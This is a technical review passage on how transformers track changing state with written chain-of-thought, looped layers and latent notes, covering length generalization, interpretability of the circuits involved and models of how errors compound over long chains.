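In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues randomly left intermediate states out of the training chains but always kept the final state. Probes could then read the next three states from the trained model's activations at the most recently written state. In the cups example, once the model had written the row for swap 3, its activations would already contain the rows for swaps 4, 5 and 6.

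The earlier version reports that more distant states became readable at later layers. Suppressing $q_i$ also made $q_{i+1}$ almost unreadable, which suggests that the model computes one state from the next in successive layers. Li, Guo and Andreas found that their silent models instead combine neighbouring updates in pairs. Working one state at a time takes more layers, but it lets the model reuse the single transition it has already learned.

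### The claim of arbitrary length

Zhang and colleagues describe a transformer with chain of thought as able to learn state tracking "for sequences of arbitrary lengths". Their test of length generalization supports only a narrow reading of this claim. They trained models on lists of up to 20 updates and tested them on longer ones.

| Updates in the test list | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
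| Transformer with written states | 0.99 | 0.983 | 0.868 | 0.527 | 0.24 | 0.088 | 0 |
| LSTM | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Errors accumulating at a constant rate can't explain the drop. At the per-step error rate for length 20, accuracy at length 23 would still have been about 0.99. The drop occurred even in the best version tested, which had GPT-2's position labels removed. Versions with position labels barely generalised.

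The claim is true in the sense that, for each length tested up to 100, a transformer was trained that succeeded at that length. The wording in the earlier version is more exact: the model learned sequences "100 times the number of layers", which is a chain of 100 for a one-layer model. These results are good evidence that written states remove the depth limit in practice. They don't show that one trained model has learned a procedure that works at every length, and the table shows that this one hadn't.

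The neurons only partly explain the failure. When the model had to write more states than in training, the neurons active in layer 11 matched the correct state much less well. But on lists only slightly longer than those in training, precision recovered in the last few steps. Zhang and colleagues conclude that activating the wrong neurons may not be the main problem. Another possible cause is difficulty finding the next update. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) tests written traces with signposts that the model can follow instead of relying on position.

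### The iteration head

Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024) took the opposite approach in *Iteration Head*, a year before Zhang and colleagues. They first designed a two-layer circuit that applies updates one at a time, then checked whether training produced it.

In this circuit, the first layer's attention head finds the marker at the end of the input, and its MLP subtracts the marker's position from the current position to get the index of the next update. The second layer's attention head fetches that update, and that layer's MLP applies it to the latest state, which is the current token.

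Cabannes and colleagues trained small transformers, with two layers and one attention head per layer, on lists of up to 32 inputs. On the light switch problem and a copying task, the attention patterns matched the design. Accuracy stayed perfect when each head could attend only to its target in the design, but fell almost to chance when either head could not attend to its target.

They also showed that finding an update and applying it are separable. They retrained only the second MLP of a model trained to copy its input, this time on the light switch problem. The model reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 20 passes through the data, so the attention it had learned for copying worked unchanged. For other tasks, they found that the transition was spread over the second MLP, parts of the second attention layer and the final conversion into tokens.

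| Job | Merrill and Sabharwal's proof | Iteration head | Trained GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the next update | count the written states and match the count with a hash | subtract the marker's position from the current one | attend to the update directly and through the separator |
| Read the last state | current token | current token | current token |
| Apply the update | one hidden unit per pair | second MLP | groups of neurons, mostly in the last three MLPs |

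The largest differences are in the search for the next update. Zhang and colleagues say the separator relays the contents of the updates, while Cabannes and colleagues' model uses it to find where the input ends. GPT-2's heads might use it for both purposes. The test in which Zhang and colleagues blocked attention to the update doesn't rule this out.

Training doesn't always produce an iteration head. When Cabannes and colleagues gave the model narrower vectors, it had trouble with the subtraction. Some models then stored each input together with the one before it and looked only at every other position. A one-layer model also learned to write correct chains for the light switch, which it must have done by some other method. The light switch took about 1,000 passes to learn from scratch, but fewer than 300 in total if a model first trained on a task where order matters. Cabannes and colleagues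 think the light switch is slow to learn because so many circuits can solve it.

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) assumes the same division of work in its theoretical analysis. In the simplified transformer it studies, attention selects each update by position, and an MLP that already encodes every single-step transition applies it. This assumption makes it easier to analyse how training extends the chain, but it is not evidence that large models work this way.

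### Larger and pretrained models

Zhang and colleagues studied only GPT-2 and left models such as Llama for future work. Nobody seems to have repeated their neuron-by-neuron analysis on a large pretrained model that writes out its states, though later studies test parts of their findings.

*Debugging code world models* (Rahmani, 2026) examines a language model trained to write out the execution of Python programs, giving each command and then the values of all the variables. On programs that repeatedly rearrange five variables, accuracy collapsed beyond 64 steps. Typically, the model wrote the wrong next command, and every later state was then wrong too. When Rahmani supplied the correct command at each step, the model still had the right final state 90% of the time after 128 steps. If errors were independent, that is about one wrong update in 1,200. The model was therefore much more reliable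 at applying an update than at finding the next one. This supports treating the two as separate tasks, although the experiment doesn't show where in the network either one happens.

In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-1.5B to find the best path through a grid of numbers, with each intermediate sum stored in a single vector. Probes could predict the next sum correctly only from around layer 20 onwards, much as the GPT-2 model produced its next state in late layers. When they merged neighbouring sums, so that each written value needed up to three times as many operations, accuracy on larger numbers dropped almost to zero. This suggests that the model can do only a limited amount of computation in one step.

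For ordinary arithmetic, *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes earlier patching work by Stolfo and colleagues with a similar result. Attention carries the numbers to the last token, and MLP blocks produce the answer. The paper also warns that patching finds components able to produce the right output but can't show the steps in between.

*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) covers longer texts. It describes a pathway of retrieving, updating and reading that Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B use when they count with written reasoning in prompts of about 10,000 tokens.

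Mouseli and Moayedi patched Qwen3-8B while it answered a question about whether a file was locked. The largest effect came from the token that stated the fact up to layer 14, from the question between layers 16 and 22, and from the final token after that. These results trace how a model looks up a written fact, but they provide little evidence about transitions because the model had no update to apply.

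Other results fit less well with a compact circuit that works mainly in late MLP blocks. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) interprets the structure it finds as a distributed sub-circuit that the model uses as needed during chain of thought. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) finds a compact circuit in four instruction-tuned models, but it consists of five groups of attention heads. Those models tracked swaps described in ordinary language without writing out intermediate steps, so they had to connect names with objects inside the prompt, whereas GPT-2 only had to look up one of 3,600 results it had learned in training.

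A model may not compute transitions even when the states are written out. In *Scaling Laws for State Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Li, Raman and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-2 XL and Pythia-1B prompts in which the state followed every action, as in "Take action M, go to state b". Unlike Zhang and colleagues' model, these had not learned the transition table in training and had to infer the rules from the prompt. They did well when there were few states and many examples, but patching showed that information about the latest action did not reach the final token, where they had to predict the next state. This suggests that the models were imitating patterns in the examples rather than combining the state with the action.

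## Chains longer than those seen in training

Zhang and colleagues' GPT-2 model, trained on lists of up to 20 swaps, mostly failed at length 25 even though it wrote out every state. Applying a swap is no harder late in the list than early, but finding the right one gets harder as the list grows.

### Finding the update and applying it

Rahmani's program-tracing model was also much better at applying a command than at finding the next one. Longer lists make this search harder partly because they contain new positions. A model trained on 20 swaps has never retrieved anything from position 21. Whether it searches by position label or looks back a fixed distance, it needs a label or distance that did not appear in training.

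Attention also gets diluted as the text grows, because softmax gives some weight to every token. Suppose the right token's score is far enough above the others to get 99% of the weight among 10 tokens. With the same margin, it gets 90% among 100 tokens and 47% among 1,000. The MLP then receives a blend of the right swap and many wrong ones, which even a perfect transition rule can't correct.

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, prove how far a learned step can extend in a simple case. Their prompts give every state a name, as in x₁ = g₁(x₀), x₂ = g₂(x₁), and the model writes the values x₀ = y₀, x₁ = y₁ and so on. To find the next update, it looks for the statement that uses the name it has just written. It needs no position labels, and the transformer in the proof has none. It has a single layer, which learns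 in two stages:

1. On chains of one update, the text contains only that update and the starting state. Attention can stay uniform while the MLP learns the transition.
2. On chains of two updates, the MLP stays fixed and attention learns to pick out the relevant statements.

How long a chain the model can solve depends on the updates. If exactly one update leads from any given state to any other, training on chains of one and two updates is enough to solve chains of length up to about $d^{c}$, where $d$ is the vocabulary size and $c$ is a constant between 0 and 1. Attention puts only about $d^{-c}$ of its weight on irrelevant statements, so the model can tolerate many more of them. If many updates lead from one state to the same next state, the solvable length grows only by a constant factor.

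The difference affects what the model should write when tracking a ball under five cups. If it writes only the ball's position, many rearrangements can produce the same result. For example, 24 of the 120 possible rearrangements move the ball from position 1 to position 3. An attention head that fetches a random wrong rearrangement will therefore give the right answer about one time in five, so training penalizes imprecise attention less. If the model writes the whole row of cups, only one rearrangement leads from each row to the next. The theorem suggests that writing the whole row should work better on chains longer than those seen in training, but Huang and colleagues did not test this directly. Their experiments compared a cyclic group of six elements with permutations of five objects, and models generalized to much longer chains only with the cyclic group.

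In the harder case, a model can provably extend its own range by training on chains it has solved itself, doubling the length each time. Nine doublings take it from 2 updates to 1,024. In experiments, several rounds of this training raised performance on the five-object task to the level of the cyclic task.

The proof measures accuracy one step at a time, assuming the earlier states in the text are correct. This assumption matters less than the assumption that states are named, because a chain stays correct until its first error and the proved error per step is very small. Zhang and colleagues' model wrote a complete group element at each step, which is the favourable case, but it had to find its updates by position because they had no names to match.

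### Learning a step without learning to extend it

*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) shows why training on intermediate states makes a step easier to learn. The model receives a string of bits and must learn to compute the parity of a hidden subset. This is harder than the light switch example, where every setting affects the answer, because the model must also learn which bits matter.

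Without intermediate states, almost every possible subset produces nearly the same average gradient, which training uses to change the weights. Kim and Suzuki prove that a small amount of adversarial noise can then prevent any method that relies on such gradients from finding the right subset. With intermediate states, the model combines the hidden bits in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on. Each written result is fully determined by one pair of earlier values and related to other pairs only by chance, so the gradient identifies the right pair immediately. If training supplies the correct earlier steps, a single gradient update is enough.

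The experiments used 64-bit inputs with hidden subsets of 8, 16 or 32 bits. On the largest subset, a model trained only on the final answer did no better than chance. A model that trained on intermediate states but had to generate its own earlier steps became unstable. Supplying the correct steps solved the problem, as did a filter that blocked later steps until the earlier ones had become informative.

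However, training and test inputs were both 64 bits long, and this design can't extend to longer ones. Its attention weights form a table with an entry for each pair of positions, so the model learns, for example, that step 70 combines positions 4 and 9. An extra bit would have no entry in the table.

In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) propose a general measure of this difficulty called globality. It is roughly the smallest number of input tokens that a model must consider together to learn anything about the answer beyond what it can learn by counting tokens. The parity of k bits has globality k, provided k is at most half the input. If the model writes a running parity, each step depends on only two tokens, the last result and the next bit. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a transformer trained from scratch can efficiently begin to learn a task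 only if the task's globality stays constant as the input grows. They also conjecture, and prove for one task, that scratch space doesn't help if there are no training labels for its contents.

### Text that makes every step look alike

Low globality makes the steps learnable but doesn't ensure that the model can take more of them than it did in training. Abbe and colleagues tested this by asking a model whether two points in a 24-point graph lay on the same loop. The written reasoning listed the points along the loop. The path had 6 steps in training and 12 in the test. The model soon learned the training task perfectly but failed the test. Both sets of graphs had the same number of points and links, so the model failed because it had come to depend on the number of steps it wrote in training, not because the input positions were unfamiliar.

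One remedy is the *inductive scratchpad*. The model writes states separated by a marker, and attends only to the question and the latest state when writing the next one. The training code hides the earlier states and renumbers the positions so that the latest state always appears to come directly after the question. Every step therefore has the same form as the first. With this format, the model could follow paths longer than those in its training data.

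In the cups example, the model's input would be the whole list of swaps and a single row, whether that row came after swap 3 or swap 300. The row doesn't show which swap comes next, and the model could no longer work this out by counting earlier rows, so each row would also have to record the number of the last swap.

The inductive scratchpad doesn't shorten the question, so a longer list still occupies positions that the model didn't see in training. For parity and one version of addition, Abbe and colleagues put random spaces between the bits or digits to spread short training inputs over more positions.

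In *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) have the model rewrite the whole problem at every step. Each step of a Turing program copies the previous one with a small change, just as a Turing machine makes a small change to its tape with each move. To add 4324 and 139, the model first writes 432e+13j(1,3). The letters e and j stand for 4 and 9 and mark the digits it has just added, and the brackets hold the carry and the result so far. The next line, 43c+1d(0,63), drops those two digits and marks the next two. The model therefore always works at the end of the remaining numbers and never has to count to find, say, the 57th digit.

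This turns most of the lookup into copying, which transformers can extend to longer text with a suitable position encoding. Hou and colleagues used an encoding in which some attention heads attend only to the last few tokens and others attend to all tokens without position labels. Their addition model also kept only the latest 500 tokens, enough to hold about two tapes of a 100-digit sum.

| Format | Task | Longest in training | Longest reported success |
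|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive scratchpad | Following a loop | 6 steps | 12 steps |
| Inductive scratchpad | Parity | 30 bits | 50–55 bits |
| Inductive scratchpad, random spaces | Addition | 10 digits | 18 digits |
| Inductive scratchpad, shifted numbers | Addition | 4 digits | 26 digits |
| Turing program | Addition | 50 digits | 100 digits |
| Turing program | Multiplication by a 1- or 3-digit number | 50 digits | 100 digits |
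| Turing program | Fitting a line by gradient descent | 50 examples | 80 examples |

The Turing programs were at least 95% accurate at the lengths in the last column. Most of the gains were about twofold, and results varied between training runs. The largest gain, from 4 to 26 digits, required a less natural input format.

Hou and colleagues also trained models on ten randomly generated Turing machines, using tapes of up to 50 symbols. The models predicted the next tape almost perfectly at two to three times that length. Each test covered only one move, so the results show that lookup and copying extend to longer tapes, but not that the models could run a machine for many moves.

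Copying the tape makes the reasoning text much longer. For 1,024 swaps, rewriting the remaining list at every step would take about 524,000 tokens, while writing only the rows would take 1,024 if each row took one token. Hou and colleagues call such reasoning text potentially very long and cumbersome.

### When written proofs help

In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) compare written reasoning with direct answers on problems longer than those seen in training. Their dataset contains over 23 million statements in propositional logic, each with a formal proof of whether it is true or false. They fine-tuned language models either to write the proof and then the verdict, or to give the verdict immediately. They trained the models on statements whose proofs were no longer than the median and tested them on statements with longer proofs.

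Writing proofs helped on broad, shallow sets, which contain many different statements with comparatively short proofs, but hurt on narrow or deep sets. On versions of the pigeonhole principle, where proofs can be exponentially long, a model with 7 billion parameters did up to 50 percentage points better without writing a proof.

This result may not count against written states, even though they should help most on long chains. The verdict takes one token however long the proof is, and a model may be able to reach it without the proof. In the narrowest set, the task was to check whether one formula appeared in a list, which attention can do directly, so a written proof adds length to a problem that doesn't need the extra depth. Tracking five cups through a long sequence has no such shortcut.

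Models that wrote proofs generally gave fewer wrong verdicts, but on deep problems they often didn't finish. Tong and colleagues also found that some correct verdicts followed invalid proofs, so the gains on broad problem sets don't all come from correct steps.

### Carrying the state in activations

Recurrent methods avoid a growing chain of thought by carrying the state forward in activations. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (Amos, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) does this while the model reads. After each short chunk of input, a small decoder writes a note such as "tails". A second module compresses the note into vectors, which the model adds to the next chunk at an early layer. The note itself is never added to the text that the main model reads.

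A Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters was fine-tuned on lists of up to N updates and tested on lists of N to 100 updates. Every version reached 100% accuracy on lengths similar to those in training.

| Task | Method | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Direct answer | 54.7% | 57.5% | 59.6% |
| Parity | Chain of thought | 12.4% | 38.1% | 64.4% |
| Parity | Thinking States | 98.4% | 99.0% | 100% |
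| Variables | Direct answer | 2.2% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Variables | Chain of thought | 6.8% | 35.5% | 87.8% |
| Variables | Thinking States | 33.8% | 87.2% | 97.7% |

Guessing gives 50% on parity, so losing track of the coin can't by itself explain the chain-of-thought model's score of 12.4%. The model may often have failed to reach a valid answer, as Tong and colleagues' models did.

The comparison changes two things. Thinking States carries the state in activations, and it also forms each note beside the update, so the model doesn't have to search for the update. Lanchantin and colleagues' Self-Notes also placed notes beside the updates but kept them in the text, and it too did much better than a scratchpad on long programs. The comparison with Thinking States doesn't include a text version like this, so it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from recurrence.

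Looped transformers repeat a block of layers instead of writing notes. In *PAR*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026, a different team from Wang, Alazali and Zhong) converted a 24-layer Qwen2.5 model by looping its middle eight layers. They trained the output after loop k to give the state after k updates. After every loop, they also rescaled each vector to the size it had after the first loop, so that its size couldn't drift.

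Trained on up to 32 swaps of five objects, this model got the whole arrangement right 95.5% of the time at 512 swaps, averaged over six training runs. The same base model trained to write out its states fell away quickly:

| Swaps | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, full arrangement correct | 100% | 35.6% | 3.1% | 0.8% | 0.8% |

The last two scores match random guessing among 120 arrangements. A constant error rate per swap can't explain the first two, because a rate that gave 35.6% accuracy at 64 swaps would give about 60% at 32, so the error rate must have risen beyond the training length.

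This is strong evidence that ordinary chain-of-thought training doesn't teach a step that models can keep applying correctly in chains longer than those seen in training. It is weaker evidence that written states in general fail on longer chains, since Wang and colleagues did not test an inductive scratchpad, a Turing program or named states.

The ablations also show that looping alone isn't enough. When models were trained on up to 16 updates, removing the rescaling limited them to less than twice the training length, and training every loop to give the final answer limited them to about twice. The full method reached 16 times the training length, the longest measurable in that test. In larger Qwen2.5 models, it still beat fixed-depth versions, but average accuracy at that length ranged from 58% to 81%, with large differences between runs.

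Looped models can also fail at lookup. In *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on sequences of 2 to 10 swaps among five people holding coloured balls. The models ran one loop per swap but were given only the final arrangement during training.

| Model | 11–19 swaps | 20–40 swaps | 40–80 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One looped layer, no position labels | 90.6% | 4.6% | 0.1% |
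| One looped layer, absolute position labels | 18.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Four wider looped layers, no position labels | 99.4% | 35.1% | 0.2% |
| Seven ordinary layers, no position labels | 28.1% | 0% | about 0% |

These models received each swap as a single token. When a swap took several tokens, as in an English sentence, the one-layer looped model with position labels was 100% accurate up to 10 swaps but only 0.3% accurate at 11 to 19. Without labels, it didn't learn the task. Running the loop more times helped a little. For one model, 25% more loops raised accuracy on 20 to 40 swaps from 20.0% to 29.4%, but tripling the number of loops raised it to only 24.4%. Jung and colleagues never trained on intermediate states, which may be one reason their models stopped generalizing to longer chains much sooner than PAR.

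In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) examined how looped models fail. In their main task, the model had to start from an entity and follow a list of relations, with up to 11 relations in training. In one type of model, the current entity stayed at a fixed position while attention moved along the list, one relation per loop. A direction in the activations marked whether a relation was due or already used. When they replaced the activations of the relation due at position 14 with those of a used one, the correct step occurred 9.4% of the time. Adding the direction back raised this to 93.8%.

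That marker grew weaker further along the list, so lookup became less reliable. The stored state also deteriorated. On inputs of length 30, the model took the correct next step only 5.5% of the time at positions 12 to 19. Inserting the stored state from a matching run of length 20, with the list of relations unchanged, raised this to 83.6%, so much of the failure at these positions came from the stored state rather than from lookup.

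In the other type of model, the output layer could still decode a state after the model had stopped being able to use it for the next step. After extra loops, the output layer decoded one entity correctly 96.9% of the time, but the score for the next step had fallen from 0.650 to 0.038. Written tokens don't degrade in this way. When a model writes C B A D E, small distortions in its activations disappear, and the next pass starts from the same token vectors however many steps came before. The tokens' position and surrounding text can still change, so lookup remains a problem for text.

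### What each method costs

| Method | Text the model must hold | Computation | Training labels | What people can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary written states | The updates and all states | One pass per written token | Every state | Every state |
| Inductive scratchpad | The updates and the latest state | One pass per written token | Every state | Every state, if saved |
| Turing program | About two tapes | One pass per symbol of every tape | Every tape | Every tape, if saved |
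| Thinking States | The input | A small decoder for each note | Every note, matched to its place in the input | Every note |
| PAR | The input | The whole input passes through the loop once per update | Every state, or final answers on shorter chains | States decoded after each loop |
| Loops trained on final answers | The input | Repeated passes over the whole input | Final answers | Sometimes intermediate states |

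Loops use less context than written states, but they can require far more computation. For 512 updates, with one token for each update and each written state, a 24-layer model that writes its states processes about 1,024 tokens through 24 layers, or roughly 25,000 token-layers. PAR processes 512 tokens through eight layers 512 times, or about 2.1 million token-layers. That is about 85 times as many, but PAR doesn't take 85 times as long because each loop processes all 512 tokens in parallel. PAR also has to stop at the right time, because its answer degrades within a few loops after it is complete. Wang and colleagues trained the output layer to also signal completion, which gave 92.9% accuracy at 512 swaps.

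Thinking States was 2.66 times as fast as chain of thought on school mathematics problems, but its accuracy was 42.2%, compared with 60.5% for chain of thought. Part of its speed comes from processing chunks in parallel when they need no note. It can do little of this on a list where every chunk contains an update.

Intermediate labels are scarce for most real text, though they are easy to generate for problems about cups. One version of PAR needs only final answers. It treats the first k updates as a shorter problem and uses the model's own answer as the target for loop k. After training on up to 16 updates, this version scored 85% on single-object questions with 256 updates, where guessing gives 20%.

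The states inside a loop are also harder to check than written ones. PAR's training makes each loop's output decodable as a state. But Liang and colleagues found that models trained only on final answers could answer correctly on long inputs even when many of the true intermediate states were hard to recover. In some of their tasks, later updates send different states to the same result, so the model can stop distinguishing those states early. Permutations don't allow this shortcut because they never turn two different rows into the same row. A looped model could still combine swaps in groups, as Li, Guo and Andreas's silent models did, and never represent some of the rows in between.

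## How errors in written states spread

Unlike the theoretical constructions, trained models make mistakes. The model computes each state from the one it wrote before, so one wrong row can make every later row wrong, even if the model applies every later swap correctly.

### The compounding-error model

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, whatever happens at the other steps. Two steps are then both right with probability p × p, three with p × p × p, and a whole chain of n steps with probability

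$$P(\text{all } n \text{ steps correct}) = p^n$$

| Accuracy per step | Chain length | Whole chain correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 36.6% |
| 0.99 | 1,000 | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 36.8% |
| 0.99931 | 1,000 | 50% |

Two of these figures are close to 37% because in both cases the model makes one error per chain on average. With an error rate of 1/n, the chance of n correct steps is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which approaches 1/e as n grows. For an even chance of 1,000 correct steps, p has to be $0.5^{1/1000}$, or about 0.99931, which is roughly one error in 1,440 steps.

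Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to get the longest chain that a model completes with probability s:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model with a per-step accuracy of p = 0.99 has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and one with p = 0.999 has an even chance of completing 693. Their scores on a test of single steps would differ by less than one percentage point. Sinha and colleagues therefore argue that slow progress on short tests can hide rapid progress on long tasks.

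Others have drawn a gloomier conclusion from the same formula. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, trace it to the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who argued in 2023 that models generating one token at a time are bound to go wrong over long outputs. They object that most tokens are easy to predict from their context, and that only a small number k of key tokens carry a real risk. Their formula is

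$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1 - e_{\text{key}})^k (1 - e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

where $e_{\text{key}}$ and $e_{\text{non}}$ are the error rates for key tokens and for the rest. If k grows more slowly than n, accuracy falls more slowly than pⁿ. Arbuzov and colleagues describe this as a synthesis of other people's findings and have not fitted it to data. It may well be right for essays, but it offers little comfort for the cups, where every swap changes the row and k grows in step with the list.

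### Testing the assumptions

Let pᵢ be the probability that step i is right given that all the earlier steps were right. The chance that the whole chain is right is then exactly p₁p₂…pₙ, even if the steps are not independent. The assumption that pᵢ is the same for every step and every problem is doubtful.

If some lists are harder than others, pⁿ underestimates how many the model completes correctly. Suppose half the lists have a step accuracy of 0.999 and the other half 0.981, for an average of 0.99. At 100 steps, the model correctly completes 90% of the easier lists and 15% of the harder ones. That is 53% overall, compared with the 37% that pⁿ gives for the average accuracy.

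*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) reports a possible case of this. Models processed a ledger for up to 400 steps, numbering each record, adding two integers and flagging repeated codes. Of 20 runs with Qwen3-32B, five failed within 25 steps and six never failed. At a constant error rate low enough for six runs to never fail, only one or two would be expected to fail within 25 steps. The evidence is thin because there were only 20 runs, and the contrast with a smaller model remained statistically significant under only one of Serval's two corrections for multiple comparisons.

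On other tasks, pⁿ overestimates accuracy because the steps get harder. Rahmani tested the program-tracing model on nested string operations, such as reversing a string and then changing its capitalization. The model wrote out the program's state as it went.

| Nested operations | Predicted by pⁿ | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | | 95.3% |
| 2 | 90.8% | 75% |
| 3 | 86.6% | 58% |
| 4 | 82.5% | 39% |
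| 5 | 78.6% | 25% |

The prediction may be a little too high, since Rahmani chose operations that the model had done well on in only ten trials each, but that can't explain a gap of more than 50 points. Rahmani attributes the gap to each operation changing how the characters group into tokens, which gives the next operation a more unusual input. On numbers, lists and other types of data, the same model got every program with five nested operations right, though it was tested on only ten programs per type.

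Qwen3-32B shows a similar decline on the A5 word problem. In *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), it named the final state correctly 62% of the time after 4 updates, 29% after 8 and 7.5% after 12. If every step had to be right, those scores would imply per-step accuracies of 0.89, 0.86 and 0.81. Part of the decline may come from the 2,048-token limit on written reasoning, which allows about 510 tokens per update with 4 updates and 170 with 12.

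### Errors that persist and errors that disappear

The effect of a wrong state on the final answer depends on the later updates. Suppose a model tracking the cups wrongly exchanges A and B at swap 3 but applies all the other swaps correctly.

| After swap | True row | Model's row |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | C D E B A | C D E A B |
| 4 (positions 1 and 2) | D C E B A | D C E A B |
| 5 (positions 4 and 5) | D C E A B | D C E B A |
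| 6 (positions 2 and 5) | D B E A C | D A E B C |

A and B stay in each other's places to the end. No sequence of correct swaps can fix this, because applying the same permutation to two different rows never makes them the same. In automata notation, if q ≠ q′, then δ(q, σ) ≠ δ(q′, σ) for every swap σ. The model can still answer a particular question correctly. It reports the ball at position 5, which is right because the ball is under C and the error affects only A and B.

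Only another mistake can bring the model back to the true row. With five cups this is rare, since a random mistake has about one chance in 119 of landing there. With a light switch, any two mistakes cancel, and the final answer is right with probability

$$\frac{1 + (2p-1)^n}{2}$$

If a model updates a two-valued state 100 times, and each update is independently correct with probability 0.99, the final state is correct in 57% of chains, although only 37% of chains contain no error, because a second error can reverse the first. Scoring only the final answers can therefore overstate the accuracy of the written states.

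Suppose the player puts the cups back in alphabetical order after swap 6. The true row and the model's row both become A B C D E, so the mistake disappears. A reset is an update that sends every state to the same result. Many updates in programs reset part of the state. For example, the statement x = 3 erases any earlier error about x, but not errors about y.

Regular resets change the formula completely. If a fraction r of the updates are resets, only mistakes since the last reset matter. Ignoring lucky cancellations, the latest state is right if the model applies the latest update correctly and that update is a reset or the previous state was right. On a long list, the accuracy A therefore settles at the value that satisfies A = p(r + (1 − r)A), which gives

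$$A = \frac{pr}{1 - p(1-r)}$$

With p = 0.99 and one reset in every ten updates, accuracy levels off at about 91%, however long the list.

### Swaps and light switches in pretrained models

*Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025) tested both kinds of update. In one task, three people each hold an apple, a banana or nothing, and swap what they are holding. In another, five switches turn the lights in three rooms on or off. Each switch sets a light to a fixed value, unlike the switch in the parity problem. The models answered questions after 0 to 10 updates in 50 simulated episodes, with or without an instruction to write out their reasoning.

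| Model | Chain of thought | Swaps: 1 | 5 | 10 | Lights: 1 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | no | 62% | 31% | 38% | 67% | 42% | 45% |
| GPT-3.5 | yes | 84% | 35% | 36% | 76% | 63% | 53% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | no | 66% | 37% | 42% | 72% | 49% | 41% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | yes | 78% | 43% | 38% | 97% | 76% | 78% |
| Llama 3 8B | no | 50% | 28% | 36% | 96% | 68% | 66% |
| Llama 3 8B | yes | 66% | 36% | 34% | 90% | 74% | 52% |
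| Llama 3 70B | no | 100% | 32% | 24% | 96% | 88% | 68% |
| Llama 3 70B | yes | 100% | 82% | 62% | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | no | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | yes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% |

Guessing gives about 33% accuracy on swaps and 50% on lights. With no updates, every model answered at least 96% of questions correctly, so they understood the tasks.

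Llama 3 70B gained the most from chain of thought. Its accuracy after ten swaps rose from below chance to 62%, still well below its score after one swap. On lights, its accuracy stayed near 98% throughout. With chain of thought, Mixtral's accuracy on swaps fell to chance by the third update, while on lights it levelled off at around 75%, roughly as the reset formula predicts.

The lights task is also easier. In the published example, four of the five switches affect each room, so if the presses are random, the last two determine the answer 96% of the time, and a model could ignore the earlier ones. Resets don't help a model that can't apply them reliably, as Llama 3 8B's scores show.

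GPT-4o's scores are weak evidence of how well it tracks changes without writing out its steps, because it probably wrote them out even when it wasn't instructed to reason. In a related task, its responses grew longer with the number of updates almost as strongly without that instruction as with it.

In that related task, people stood in a line and changed places. In one variant, Rezaee and colleagues replaced the swaps with moves such as "5 units to the left", and models generally did better. The models added up each person's moves separately, much as one can count flips of a light switch in any order. A mistake about one person's position therefore does not affect the others.

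### Models that err more after their own errors

Sinha and colleagues tested longer chains with a running sum. The prompt gives a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. At every turn the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to the total and writes the new total. Adding the same number to two different totals keeps them different, so a wrong total stays wrong unless a later mistake cancels the error.

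All the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models except the two smallest were nearly perfect at the first turn. But the best of them, Qwen3-32B without extended reasoning, completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time. That result corresponds to a constant accuracy of about 0.955 per turn, well below its accuracy at the first turn.

The models had almost no trouble looking up words or adding pairs of numbers as separate tasks, even over many turns. Their performance declined slowly when they kept a running total of numbers given directly. Combining the lookup with the running total was much harder, so the difficulty seems to come from doing both at once, not from the arithmetic.

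Accuracy also fell from turn to turn, even though Sinha and colleagues scored each update relative to the model's previous total, right or wrong. To separate the effect of the text's length from that of earlier errors, they rewrote the earlier answers in the conversation. When all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, so length mattered. Accuracy fell further as they added more errors to the history, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. A plausible reason is that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will continue a record full of mistakes with another mistake.

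Very large models without extended reasoning, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was error-free, but they did worse when it contained errors.

Self-conditioning begins only after a mistake, so it can't reduce the chance of completing a chain without errors. It makes later steps less accurate and recovery less likely. This matters most in tasks where an isolated error would otherwise do little harm, such as those with frequent resets.

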